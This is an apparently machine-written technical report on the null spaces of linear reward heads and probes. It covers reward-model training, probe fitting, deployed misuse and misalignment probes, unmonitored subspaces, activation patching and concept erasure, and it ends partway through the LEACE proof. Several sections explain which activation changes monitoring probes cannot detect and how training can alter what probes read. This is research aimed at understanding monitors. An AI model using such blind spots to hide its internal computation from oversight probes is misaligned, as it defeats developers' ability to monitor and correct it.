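# The null space of linear reward heads and probes, and how optimization uses it

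## How reward heads and probes read a network

Reward heads and probes are small functions that turn a neural network's internal state into a single score. A reward head is the final part of a reward model, a network that grades a language model's responses during training. A probe is a classifier that detects a concept in a model's internal state, such as toxicity or a request for help with a cyberattack. In their simplest form, both compute a weighted sum of the thousands of numbers that make up the internal state. Very different internal states can produce the same sum, and the changes that don't affect the sum make up its null space. These changes matter because developers train models to raise such scores and rely on the same kind of score to catch misuse.

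### Activations and the residual stream

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. It represents each token as a long list of numbers, which its layers revise one after another. These intermediate numbers are usually called activations, as in Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). In this report, an activation is the whole list at one layer for one token, written as a vector h with d entries.

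In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer adds to the vector it receives rather than replacing it. The running total is called the residual stream. It starts as the token's embedding, a vector looked up from a table. In each layer, an attention sublayer adds information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each token's vector separately and adds the result. Each MLP neuron contributes one fixed vector, scaled by how strongly the neuron fires (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*).

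Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, a software library for studying reward models, writes the final state as

h_final = h_embed + Σ (attn_ℓ + mlp_ℓ), summed over all layers ℓ.

One of the models in that study, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, has 32 layers and d = 4,096. Its final activation is therefore the sum of 65 vectors with 4,096 entries each, one from the embedding and two from each layer.

### The reward head

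People find it hard to give a response a consistent grade out of ten and much easier to say which of two responses is better. Reward models therefore usually learn from preference pairs: one prompt, two responses, and a label for the one that a human or an AI judge preferred. The Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians devised for ranking competitors from paired comparisons, connects such labels to scores. It gives each response a score r and sets the probability that A beats B to

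P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ, the sigmoid, squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The training loss for a pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual choice:

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected).

When the two responses have equal scores, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. The loss falls to 0.13 if the chosen response scores 2 points higher than the rejected one, and rises to 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower. Gradient descent adjusts every weight slightly to lower the loss, and over many thousands of pairs this raises the scores of chosen responses relative to rejected ones.

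To build a reward model, developers usually take an existing language model, remove the final part that produces next-token probabilities, and put in its place a linear function of the activation at the last token:

r = w·h + b.

The reward head computes r = w·h + b from an activation h, where w is a vector of d weights, b is a constant, and w·h multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products. Substituting this into the loss gives r_chosen − r_rejected = w·(h_chosen − h_rejected), because b cancels. The loss on a preference pair therefore depends on the two activations only through their difference along the direction w.

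Because the head is linear and the residual stream is a sum, the reward is exactly the sum of w·h_embed, the terms w·attn_ℓ and w·mlp_ℓ from every layer, and b. (Nadaf folds a last normalising step into w.) Applying w to the stream at an earlier layer gives a running score, which shows how far apart two responses already are at that point. In Skywork, the gap first reached half its final size about 90% of the way through the network. In ArmoRM, a reward model that scores 19 objectives and mixes them according to the prompt, it did so between 64% and 78% of the way through, depending on the kind of pair. Earlier layers in Skywork may still hold the relevant information in directions to which w gives no weight.

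A component's share of the score in this decomposition is not a reliable measure of its importance. Nadaf tested this on about 695 preference pairs per model by swapping a component's output between the preferred and the rejected response, rerunning the network, and recording how much the reward changed. The ranking by share did not predict the ranking by effect, with a mean rank correlation of −0.256 in Skywork and −0.027 in ArmoRM. Although the head is linear, the network that feeds it is not, and later layers can amplify or compensate for a change in an earlier one.

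### Fitting a probe

A linear probe has the same form as a reward head, w·h + b, but is trained differently. When developers train a reward model, they usually adjust the whole network along with the head, so the network can learn to encode relevant information in a form the head can read. To train a probe, they run a fixed network on labelled examples, store the activations from a chosen layer, and fit only w and b, so the network's encoding doesn't adapt to the probe.

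Researchers usually fit probes with logistic regression. The sigmoid turns the probe's score into a probability p that the concept is present, and the cross-entropy loss is −log p for a positive example and −log(1 − p) for a negative one. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, fitted probes this way at Google DeepMind to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They took activations from a layer in the middle of the model and made 1,000 passes over the training set. Each label applies to a whole text, so their simplest probe scores each token and averages the scores. If the average exceeds a threshold, the system can intervene.

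Other designs vary the input or the averaging. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe at Anthropic that can join the activations of several layers into one longer vector before applying the weights. During training, the probe averages its scores over a sliding window of tokens so that one stray token does not flag a whole conversation. In long texts, however, averaging dilutes a short harmful passage. Kramár and colleagues got better results on long texts with probes that keep the highest-scoring token or window. Several of their probes are not linear because they first pass the activations through a small neural network.

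Difference of class means is a simpler way to get w. Average the activations of the positive examples, average those of the negative examples, and subtract:

w = mean(h | concept present) − mean(h | concept absent).

This needs no iterative training and can work well with only a few well-matched examples. Contrast pairs, texts that differ in little except the concept, are a natural source of these examples. In earlier work, Anthropic built linear detectors from pairs as simple as the question of whether the model is doing something dangerous, answered once with "yes" and once with "no". The detectors identified the prompts that would set off bad behaviour in models that researchers had trained to misbehave in response to a hidden trigger.

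Difference of means and logistic regression can give different directions for the same concept. For example, an activation might have two entries, where the first holds the label (1 or 0) plus random noise and the second holds the same noise alone. The class means differ only in the first entry, so the difference of means gives w = (1, 0), and the noise stays in the score. Logistic regression gives a multiple of (1, −1), which subtracts the noise and recovers the label. A probe is therefore one of several directions that predict a concept, and its weights depend on the fitting method and the data as well as on the network.

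### Scoring a probe

Researchers commonly grade a detector by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly drawn positive example scores above a randomly drawn negative one. Suppose three positives score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two negatives score 0.5 and 0.2. The positive scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The Anthropic detectors built from contrast pairs scored above 0.99.

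AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so adding a constant to all of them or doubling them does not change it. A working system also needs a threshold, and a good ordering does not guarantee good decisions at any particular threshold. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to detect hallucinations, meaning false claims that a model presents as fact. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.94 on held-out data. In use, at a fixed threshold of 0.7, 85% of the claims it flagged were hallucinations, but it caught only 56% of all hallucinations. The threshold explains at most part of that result, because the probe now ran on the activations of a further-trained model, and another probe had replaced the human-scale grader model in marking out the claims.

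A high AUROC is evidence that the activations carry information about a concept, but it doesn't show that the network uses that information. Testing whether it does requires an intervention that changes the activation along w and a check of whether the network's behaviour changes.

### The policy and the KL penalty

Reinforcement learning uses the score to train a model, called the policy. The policy writes responses to a set of prompts, and a reward model or some other grader scores each response. An update to the policy's weights then makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely, and the cycle repeats.

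Left to run, this can carry the policy a long way from ordinary text, into responses unlike anything in the reward model's training data, where its scores deserve little trust. Developers often add a penalty for distance from the starting model. The policy π then maximises

average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where π₀ is the starting model and β sets the strength of the penalty. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence: the average, over responses y that the policy writes, of log(π(y) / π₀(y)). A response that had a probability of 1% under the starting model and has 10% under the policy adds log 10, about 2.3, to that average, weighted by how often the policy writes it. The penalty compares probabilities of text. Activations do not appear in the formula, so two networks with identical output probabilities incur the same penalty however differently they compute them.

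### Two places to put the readout

Reward heads and probes are both readouts, functions that map an activation to a score. How training can affect the score depends on which network's activations the readout takes.

An external readout runs on a separate or frozen model that takes the policy's finished text as input. An ordinary reward model, for example, scores a text y as w·h₀(y) + b, where h₀ comes from a network that the policy's training does not update. The policy's weights affect the score only through the text the policy writes, so two policies that write the same text get the same score even if their internal activations differ.

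An internal readout scores text y from the policy's own activations, as w·h_θ(y) + b, where θ stands for the policy's weights. These weights determine both the text and how the policy encodes it, so the same sentence can score differently before and after an update. The score can change as a by-product, since any update shifts activations somewhat, or because developers train the policy directly on the score's gradient with respect to θ.

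Prasad and colleagues used both placements in one system. They trained a 12-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 to retract or correct its own hallucinations, and took the reward from probes because this was cheaper than grading with a large model that had web search. They estimated that computing rewards for 300 training steps cost about $3,800 with probes, against roughly $344,000 with the large model. They ran the reward probes on a frozen copy of the starting model so that the policy could not raise its reward by altering the activations under the probes. The probes that searched for hallucinations during use ran on the policy itself, and training never rewarded or penalised their output.

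After training, Prasad and colleagues applied the reward probes to the policy's activations and used them to pick the best of 32 attempts at each correction. The success rates were almost the same as with the frozen copy, so 360 steps of training had left the encoding close enough to the original for the old probes to keep working. The comparison used a single training run, and training had never pushed the policy to change what those probes read. They think it plausible that further optimization would change this result.

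### Probes in deployed systems

Probes require little extra computation because the model has already computed the activations, and in 2026 the largest AI companies use them on live traffic. The findings of Kramár and colleagues informed probes that Google has deployed in Gemini to detect misuse. In their tests, the best probes roughly matched a prompted language model at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost, and did better when they passed uncertain cases to such a model. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a similar system, in which a linear probe screens every exchange with Claude, the company's model, for content related to weapons of mass destruction and sends suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. This adds about 1% to the computation. Fortune (2026) reported in February that Anthropic was adding probes to flag potential cyber misuse in real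 time.

OpenAI applies the technique to its own models' conduct as well as to users' requests. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as "Layer 0" of internal monitoring, beneath a model-based reviewer and an investigative agent. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, gives a reason to expect more of this: newer models solve more problems without writing their reasoning down, so monitors that rely on written reasoning may catch less, and inspecting activations directly becomes more urgent.

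Each of these systems reduces many numbers to a single score. Skywork's reward head takes in 4,096 numbers and returns one, as does a linear probe on a model of that width. What can change inside the network, or in the text it writes, while the score stays the same?

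## The null space of a readout, defined exactly

Adding a change v to an activation h turns the score w·h + b into w·(h + v) + b, which is the old score plus w·v. The score stays the same exactly when w·v = 0. The null space of w is the set of all such changes:

N(w) = {v : w·v = 0}.

The constant b does not affect the null space. Neither does applying a sigmoid to the weighted sum, because two probabilities are equal exactly when the sums that produced them are equal.

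Suppose a readout on activations with three entries has w = (2, 1, 0) and b = 0. The activation h = (1, 1, 1) then scores 2 + 1 + 0 = 3. Adding v = (1, −2, 5) gives (2, −1, 6), which scores 4 − 1 + 0 = 3. Adding any multiple of v also leaves the score at 3. Every change in this null space is a combination of (1, −2, 0) and (0, 0, 1), so the null space has two dimensions out of three. The condition w·v = 0 is a single equation, so it removes one dimension. A readout on d numbers therefore has a null space of d − 1 dimensions, which for Skywork's reward head is 4,095 out of 4,096.

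That figure is the number of independent ways to change an activation without changing the score. It doesn't measure how much relevant information the readout misses, since one direction may carry more of it than a thousand others.

A second readout shrinks the null space. The probe u = (0, 1, 1) gives h a score of 2, and the change (1, −2, 5) raises that score to 5, though it leaves w's score the same. Both scores stay the same only for changes v with w·v = 0 and u·v = 0, which are the multiples of (1, −2, 2). For k readouts, the weight vectors form the rows of a matrix W, and the null space is all v with Wv = 0. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) use the same definition in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*. The dimension of the null space is d minus the rank of W, which is the number of linearly independent rows. If all k readouts are independent,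 the dimension is d − k.

Adding a probe shrinks the null space only if the probe is linearly independent of the others. A third probe (2, 2, 1) is the sum of the first two, so it leaves the null space unchanged. A hundred independent probes on a 4,096-dimensional activation would still leave a 3,996-dimensional subspace that none of them detects, called the unmonitored subspace.

Readouts that first pass the activation through a small neural network, like several of the Gemini probes, have no single null space, because the set of changes that do not affect the score depends on the activation. For small changes, the gradient of the score at the current activation takes the place of w.

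### What depends on the choice of distance

The condition w·v = 0 involves no lengths or angles. People often want to know, however, how much of a change a readout registers, and to answer that they split the change into a read part along w and an unread part in the null space:

v = (w·v / w·w) w + remainder.

With w = (2, 1, 0), the change v = (1, 0, 0) raises the score by 2. The read part of v is (0.8, 0.4, 0) and its unread part is (0.2, −0.4, 0). The read part accounts for 80% of the squared length of v.

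If we write the same activations in units that double every value of the first entry, the first weight has to halve to keep all scores the same. The readout becomes (1, 1, 0), the change becomes (2, 0, 0), and the score still rises by 2. But the split now gives (1, 1, 0) and (1, −1, 0), two parts of equal length, so the readout registers 50% of the change. In the old units, the unread part is (0.5, −1, 0), which lies in the same null space as before. Rescaling therefore alters how much of the change is assigned to the null space, even though the null space itself stays the same.

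In general, for any invertible matrix A, if activations h become Ah, changes v become Av and readout weights w become A^(−T)w, where A^(−T) is the inverse transpose of A, then the product w·v stays the same. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) sorts common measurements by which of these transformations preserve them. Every invertible map preserves the span of a set of vectors, the containment of one subspace in another and the exact rank of a matrix. Angles, cosines and orthogonality are preserved only by rotations, reflections and uniform scaling.

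*Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (Cain, 2026) measures the size of this effect in a small experiment on trained networks. It inserts an invertible map after a hidden layer and applies the inverse to the weights that follow, so the network computes the same function. In a network trained on handwritten digits, all predictions stayed the same, but the cosine between pairs of activations changed by 0.133 on average. In an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, it changed by 0.050. In both networks, the overlap between each example's ten nearest neighbours before and after the change was about 0.72, where 1 means the same ten.

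Whitening is a common way to choose the units from the data. It multiplies activations by Σ^(−1/2), where Σ is their covariance matrix, so that they vary equally in every direction. In whitened coordinates the read part of a change, translated back, is

(w·v / w·Σw) Σw.

Each entry of Σw is the covariance between one entry of the activation and the score, so the read part is the change in activation that a linear regression on the data would predict from the change in score. Suppose the three entries in the example are uncorrelated, and the first has a standard deviation of 0.5 while the others have 1. Whitening then doubles the first entry, and the readout registers 50% of the change, as above. If the first entry has a standard deviation of 2 instead, whitening halves it and the share rises to 94%.

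Other inner products are based on the model's concepts. Park and colleagues proposed one under which concepts that can vary separately are orthogonal. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that changing the coordinates of the model's states, with a matching change to its token vectors, leaves every next-token probability the same. The outputs alone therefore can't determine which geometry is right.

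A developer has one trained network with one set of coordinates, so its Euclidean geometry is arguably a fact about that network. Yao and colleagues accept this, but add that such a fact may be specific to that training run unless someone shows that it holds across others. This argument for Euclidean geometry is stronger in the residual stream, where most probes take their input, than elsewhere. Inside an attention head, any invertible map applied to the queries can be undone in the keys, so angles there have no fixed meaning. That map leaves the residual stream unchanged. Even in the residual stream, a statement such as "the probe registers 5% of the change" should be reported with the metric.

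The metric can also enter earlier, when the probe is fitted. A difference of class means, m, is a change in activation, but a difference-of-means probe uses it as the readout weights w. After a change of units A, the new difference of means is Am, whereas keeping the old scores would require the weights A^(−T)m, which have a different null space. Unpenalized logistic regression avoids this because its fitted weights change with the units in a way that preserves the scores. Adding the usual squared penalty on the weights makes the null space depend on the units again.

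### Random directions in high dimensions

In a space of thousands of dimensions, a direction picked at random is nearly orthogonal to any given w. If we rotate the axes so that w points along the first one, the cosine between w and a random vector of length 1 is the vector's first entry. The squares of the vector's d entries add up to 1 and all have the same average, so each averages 1/d. The typical size of the cosine is therefore about 1/√d. For d = 4,096 this is 1/64, or 0.016, which corresponds to an angle of about 89.1 degrees. About 95% of random directions have a cosine between −0.03 and 0.03.

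A random change of activation thus has, on average, one part in 4,096 of its squared length along w. Near-orthogonality is therefore weak evidence. If a concept's direction has a cosine of 0.01 with a reward head, training may have separated the two, or the small cosine may be due to chance. Yao and colleagues cite the related argument that near-orthogonality between concepts can arise generically in high dimensions and that whitening can produce it.

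The changes that real inputs cause are less random than this. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) compared pairs of inputs that call for different answers, and measured the last state before the output in thirteen language models. The median angle between the average change of state and the direction that separates the two answers was 79.7 degrees. The cosine of that angle is 0.18, more than ten times the random value for 4,096 dimensions, but about 97% of the squared length is still unread on the Euclidean measure.

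### The effective null space

Exact zeros are rare in trained weights. Suppose a developer runs two probes with weights (2, 1, 0) and (2, 1, 0.01). These weight vectors are linearly independent, so their joint null space has only one dimension, the multiples of (1, −2, 0). But a change of (0, 0, 1) moves the second score by just 0.01 and leaves the first unchanged, so for practical purposes it belongs with the changes that affect neither score.

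The singular value decomposition W = UΣVᵀ makes this precise. Here Σ now stands for a diagonal matrix of singular values, and the columns of V are orthogonal directions in activation space. A change of length 1 along the i-th direction changes the output by length σ_i, so each singular value is a gain. For the two probes, the gains are about 3.2 and 0.007. The effective null space consists of the directions whose gain is below some small threshold. Unlike the exact null space, it depends on the metric used to measure length, because the gains and the threshold do.

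The best-studied example is the unembedding matrix, the final part of a language model, which turns the last activation into one number per token, called a logit. Softmax then converts the logits into probabilities. In GPT-2 Small the matrix maps 768 numbers to 50,257, which is more than enough outputs for every direction to affect the logits. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, found that its singular values nevertheless drop sharply towards zero near the 755th. They took the 12 directions with the smallest singular values as the effective null space.

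Some neurons in the last layer, known as entropy neurons, write almost entirely into the effective null space. Their output weights are unusually large, which is surprising because training penalises large weights and these neurons have little direct effect on the logits. They act through LayerNorm, a step just before the unembedding that subtracts the mean of the activation's entries and divides by their standard deviation. When an entropy neuron adds a large vector in the effective null space, the standard deviation grows, so the rest of the activation shrinks and the logits move closer together. For example, if two tokens have logits of 4 and 0, the first gets 98% of the probability. Doubling the divisor changes the logits to 2 and 0, which lowers the model's confidence in the first token to 88% but leaves it the most likely.

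To test this, Stolfo and colleagues replaced a neuron's activity with its average over a dataset and recorded the change in the model's loss, both with LayerNorm free to rescale and with its divisor held fixed. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, the two results were about the same. For six entropy neurons, fixing the divisor removed much of the effect, and in some cases most of it. The researchers also found entropy neurons in several model families, in models up to the size of LLaMA2 7B.

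*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) tests this more directly by retraining GPT-2 Medium to work without LayerNorm's non-linear step. The same three entropy neurons remained but had no effect, and the retrained models were overconfident. Entropy neurons may also do more than adjust confidence. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) reports that switching them off affected whether a model answered from its prompt or from its stored knowledge, and that switching off random sets of neurons had less effect.

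The same mechanism affects a reward head that reads a normalised activation. Llama models, on which Skywork builds, divide the final activation by the root mean square of its entries. In the three-entry example, h = (1, 1, 1) has a root mean square of 1 and scores 3. Adding (1, −2, 5) gives (2, −1, 6), which has a root mean square of 3.70 and scores 3/3.70, or 0.81. The score changes even though (1, −2, 5) is in the null space of w, because the addition comes before normalisation and w is applied after it. A claim that a change does not affect a readout holds only for changes made at the exact point where the readout takes its input.

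### Unread information and absent information

One way two inputs can receive the same score is for their activations to differ only by a vector in the readout's null space. The activations still contain the information that distinguishes the inputs, and another readout applied to the same activations could detect it. For example, the first readout gave the activations (1, 1, 1) and (2, −1, 6) the same score, but the probe (0, 1, 1) distinguished them.

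In the other case, the network has already mapped both inputs to the same activation. That activation contains no information about which of the two inputs produced it, so any readout of it, linear or not, gives the same output for both.

Information can pass from the first condition to the second within a single layer. In GPT-2 Small, each MLP sublayer computes 3,072 numbers, then multiplies them by a matrix to produce 768. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, point out that this matrix must have a null space of at least 2,304 dimensions, three quarters of the input dimensions. A probe on the 3,072 numbers could find information in that null space, but a probe on the sublayer's output could not, unless the same information also took another route. The residual stream often provides one, since each layer adds its output to that of earlier layers.

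If a blind spot comes from information that is present but unread, adding a probe at the same layer can help. If the information is absent, the developer has to use a different layer or token position, or retrain the network to preserve it. Absent information may be the more serious problem for an external reward model, because its network can discard a difference between two responses well before the reward head.

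A newly trained probe can help tell the cases apart, but only if it succeeds. If it predicts the concept on fresh examples, the information is present. If a linear probe fails, the information may be absent, the probe may have had too few training examples, or the network may encode the information in a form that satisfies linear guardedness, meaning that no linear classifier beats a constant guess.

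### The behavioural null space

A probe is one reader of an activation among many. The network's later layers read the same vector, and they determine what the model writes. Grant and colleagues define a null space for this reader too. Let ψ be any function of an activation, for example all the computation from a given layer to the output, and let X be a set of activations. The behavioural null space is

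N(ψ, X) = {v : ψ(x + v) = ψ(x) for every x in X}.

If ψ is a single matrix, this is the ordinary null space. If ψ is a stretch of network, the set need not be flat or extend forever in any direction. Suppose later layers use only the sign of some number, and that number is 2 or 3 on the activations in X. Subtracting 1 leaves the sign unchanged, so that change is in the behavioural null space, but subtracting 4 reverses the sign, so a multiple of the same change is not.

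We can compare this with the readout's null space by using w = (2, 1, 0) again and assuming that the rest of the network depends only on the third entry.

| Change to the activation | Effect on the probe's score | Effect on the quantity that later layers use |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | +2 | 0 |
| (1, −2, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (1, −2, 5) | 0 | +5 |

The change (1, 0, 0) raises the score without changing the model's behaviour, which could cause a false alarm. The change (1, −2, 0) affects neither the score nor the behaviour. The risk comes from changes like (1, −2, 5), which alter the behaviour but not the score. The size of a readout's null space therefore matters less than how much of it lies outside the behavioural null space.

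Nothing follows the reward head in a reward model, so the two null spaces at that point are the same for that model. But the behaviour that matters is the policy's, and what its text does for the reader. Two responses can differ greatly in what they do for the reader even when the difference between their activations in the reward model lies in the null space of w.

Measuring a behavioural null space in a large model is hard, but for small changes to the activation we can use the Jacobian J(x), the matrix of rates at which each logit responds to each entry of the activation on input x. A change v₀ in the null space of J(x), meaning J(x)v₀ = 0, has no effect on the logits to first order. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) applies this to steering vectors, which researchers add to activations to shift a trait such as formality.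 If v is a steering vector, then v and v + v₀ steer the output on that input equally well to first order, so we can't conclude from successful steering that v is the direction the model uses.

Venkatesh and Kurapath's argument holds wherever such a null space exists, but their estimate of its size does not follow from their data. They collected activations for 200 prompts and counted the directions in which these varied noticeably, finding 57 to 63 out of 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B. They treated the rest as null, and reported null-space shares of 86% to 94% across two models. Two hundred activations can't vary in more than 200 directions, so this method would count most of the 4,096 as null in any network. Also, a change in a direction where activations seldom vary may still have a strong effect. They acknowledge that they did not check whether their estimate matches the null space of the Jacobian.

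Another of their experiments shows how much the null space depends on the choice of behaviour, because some vectors were close to null for a formality classifier but far from null for the model's output. They added random vectors orthogonal to the steering vector and scored the resulting texts for five traits. The scores changed by an average of only about 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen2.5-3B, but the added vectors had large effects on the logits. For formality in Llama, the steering vector moved the logits by a distance of 119, and an orthogonal vector of the same length moved them by a further 64.

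Whether a change has an effect also depends on the set of situations considered. Grant and colleagues describe dormant changes, which have no effect in some contexts and alter behaviour in others. In their small example network, an added vector produces the intended answer, class A, as long as a separate context value stays below 0.75. Above that, the network chooses class C. Without the added vector, the network can't choose class C while the context value is below 1. Testing only context values below 0.75 would therefore miss the problem. Ruling out dormant changes would require testing every possible context, which Grant and colleagues consider infeasible in practice.

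### The dispute over dormant pathways

Activation patching can make an unread direction appear to drive behaviour, and researchers have argued at length about this effect. In activation patching, they run a model on one input, replace part of an activation with its value from another input, and observe the output. If the output follows the second input, they usually conclude that the replaced part carries the relevant information.

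Makelov, Lange and Nanda built a network with three hidden units in which this conclusion seems wrong. The network turns an input x into h = (x, 0, x) and outputs 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃, which is x. The first entry varies with the input but has a weight of 0, so they call its direction causally disconnected. The second entry has a weight of 2 but is always 0, so they call its direction dormant. The input therefore affects the output only through the third entry.

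Take x = 1 and patch in the value from x = 5 along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which mixes the first two entries. The difference of 4 in the first entry becomes an increase of 2 in each, so h changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output is now 0 + 4 + 1 = 5, the same as for x = 5. The patch leaves the third entry unchanged and moves unread information from the disconnected direction into the dormant one.

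They then looked for the same thing in GPT-2 Small, using sentences that introduce two people, repeat one of the names and break off where the other belongs. If Mary and John go shopping and John then hands some milk to someone, the right continuation is "Mary". They trained a direction in the hidden activations of one MLP sublayer so that patching along it would push the model towards the wrong name. Patching along this direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%. After they removed the part of the direction in the null space of the sublayer's output matrix, patching reduced the preference by only 13.5%. Patching the sublayer's entire hidden activation raised the preference by 8%. They concluded that the trained direction had created a pathway that the model does not normally use. A direction trained in the residual stream passed the same test, with the reduction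 going from 140.7% to 127.5%.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, applied the test to the third entry of the toy network, which everyone agrees is the real carrier. The direction (0, 0, 1) splits into a null-space part (0, −0.4, 0.8) and a remainder (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along the remainder alone moves the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, which is only 20% of the full effect. The test therefore rejects a direction it should accept. Wu and colleagues argue that there is no reason to expect natural variation in activations to be orthogonal to the null space of later weights, and that the supposed illusion is an ordinary fact about the network's geometry. They also consider the GPT-2 evidence weak, because patching along the trained direction changed the model's actual answer in only 4.2% of cases.

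Makelov and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They noted that in the toy network the labels "disconnected" and "dormant" depend on the choice of axes, and that a rotation makes the illusory direction the faithful one. They also argued that a component that shifts nearly half of the preference matters even if it rarely flips the answer alone, since several components often contribute to one signal. The reply does show that the test fails as a general rule, because splitting a direction into a null-space part and an orthogonal remainder depends on a metric, and the 20% comes from the Euclidean one. But the reply does not refute the 8% result. Copying the whole activation transfers everything the sublayer computed, and it did not have the effect that the trained direction had.

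Tanyel and Ayvaz generalise that comparison. They prove that, to first order, the effects of patching orthogonal parts of a state add up to the effect of patching the whole, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if patching the rest moves the output in the opposite direction. In six small models, patching such directions, trained with a common method, had a significantly larger effect than patching the whole state at 16,489 of the 18,221 places they examined. Most of the excess disappeared when they changed only the training objective, so that it targeted the whole-state effect instead of rewarding a larger one. The excess therefore seems to come largely from optimizing for a large effect, which favours combining unread variation with directions that affect the output.

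How often a patch works through an unused pathway is less clear. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) kept later neurons within their range on natural inputs and checked whether successful patches still worked. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful patches depended on activity outside that range. About 30% did in one test on Qwen2.5-7B, where Liu and Chen kept the search for a direction away from the main places that carry the answer. The method can miss pathways in which every neuron stays within its usual range and only the combination of values is new.

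Liu and Chen also tested whether one could judge a change without running the later layers, by measuring how far it moves an activation from natural ones. In a synthetic network with known ground truth, distance thresholds that caught 90% of the harmful changes also flagged 93% to 100% of the harmless changes in the null space. How unusual an activation is doesn't reliably show how much it affects behaviour, so one has to run the rest of the network to find out.

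## What concept erasure shows about information outside a probe

One way to find out how much a probe misses is to remove its direction from the activations and train a new probe on what remains. This procedure comes from research on concept erasure, which alters activations so that classifiers can no longer predict a concept from them. Much of that research aims to keep classifiers from using attributes such as gender or race.

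Suppose an activation has two entries, each a noisy copy of a concept z, which is 1 when the concept is present and −1 when it is absent:

h₁ = z + noise, h₂ = z + noise.

The two noise terms are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1 in h₁ and 2 in h₂. A probe that reads only h₁ classifies 84% of examples correctly. Setting h₁ to zero makes that probe useless, but a new probe on h₂ still classifies 69% correctly.

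The best linear probe uses both entries, with weights proportional to (4, 1), and gets 87% right. Deleting the direction (4, 1) does not remove the concept either, because the direction (1, −4) remains. A new probe can use h₁ − 4h₂, which equals −3z plus noise, to get 65% right.

### Iterative null-space projection

If one deletion is not enough, an obvious remedy is to repeat it. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative null-space projection (INLP), which works as follows:

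1. Train a linear classifier with weights w to predict the concept.
2. Project every activation onto the null space of w by replacing h with h − (w·h / w·w) w. The classifier now gives every input the same score.
3. Train a new classifier on the projected activations, and project again.
4. Stop when no new linear classifier does better than guessing the most common class.

For a yes-or-no concept, each round removes one dimension. Ravfogel and colleagues proved that the successive weight vectors are orthogonal and that the combined operation projects onto the intersection of their null spaces. The projection therefore keeps only the part of the activation that has no effect on any of the trained classifiers' outputs.

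They tested INLP on GloVe word vectors, using 7,500 male-associated words, 7,500 female-associated words and 7,500 neutral ones. At first, a linear classifier separated the male and female words perfectly. After 35 rounds of INLP, its accuracy was 49.3%. They concluded that dozens to hundreds of orthogonal directions span the gender information in these vectors.

*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) showed that removing a single direction from the same word vectors, the difference between the two class means, achieved what took INLP 10 to 15 rounds. The number of rounds therefore does not measure the dimension of a concept. INLP needed more rounds because its classifier was a support vector machine, which is trained to find the widest gap between the classes. The points near the gap determine the classifier's weights, and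 the many points further away have little or no influence, so the direction INLP deletes can differ a good deal from the difference of means.

The extra rounds also removed unrelated information. INLP had improved some general measures of the word vectors more than the single projection did, but Haghighatkhah and colleagues got the same improvements by following their single projection with random ones. *Shielded Representations* (2023) notes a related problem, which is that each projection shortens the vectors, and enough of them would reduce every vector to zero.

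The number of INLP rounds still matters for monitoring. Each INLP classifier gives the same scores on the original activations as on the projected ones it was trained on, because its weights are orthogonal to the directions removed in earlier rounds. So if a concept takes ten rounds to remove, ten mutually orthogonal probes could detect it, at least weakly. If a developer runs only one of them, the other nine directions lie in that probe's null space.

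### The condition for every linear probe to fail

In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) found an exact condition that makes repeated searching unnecessary. By their definition, activations linearly guard a concept if, for any convex loss such as cross-entropy, no linear predictor w·h + b has a lower expected loss than the best constant guess. They proved that this holds exactly when every class has the same mean activation.

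One half of the proof assumes that the class means are equal. By Jensen's inequality, if the loss is convex, replacing every score in a class with the average score for that class cannot raise the expected loss. This average is w·m + b, where m is the class mean, so it is the same for every class when the means are equal. Always guessing that score therefore does at least as well as the probe.

The other half starts from a constant guess that no linear predictor can beat. At that guess w is zero, and no small change in w may lower the loss, so the gradient must be zero. For a concept present in a share p of the examples, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss there is

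p(1 − p)(m₀ − m₁),

where m₁ and m₀ are the mean activations with and without the concept. It is zero only if the means are equal. An equivalent condition is that the covariance between the label and every entry of the activation is zero.

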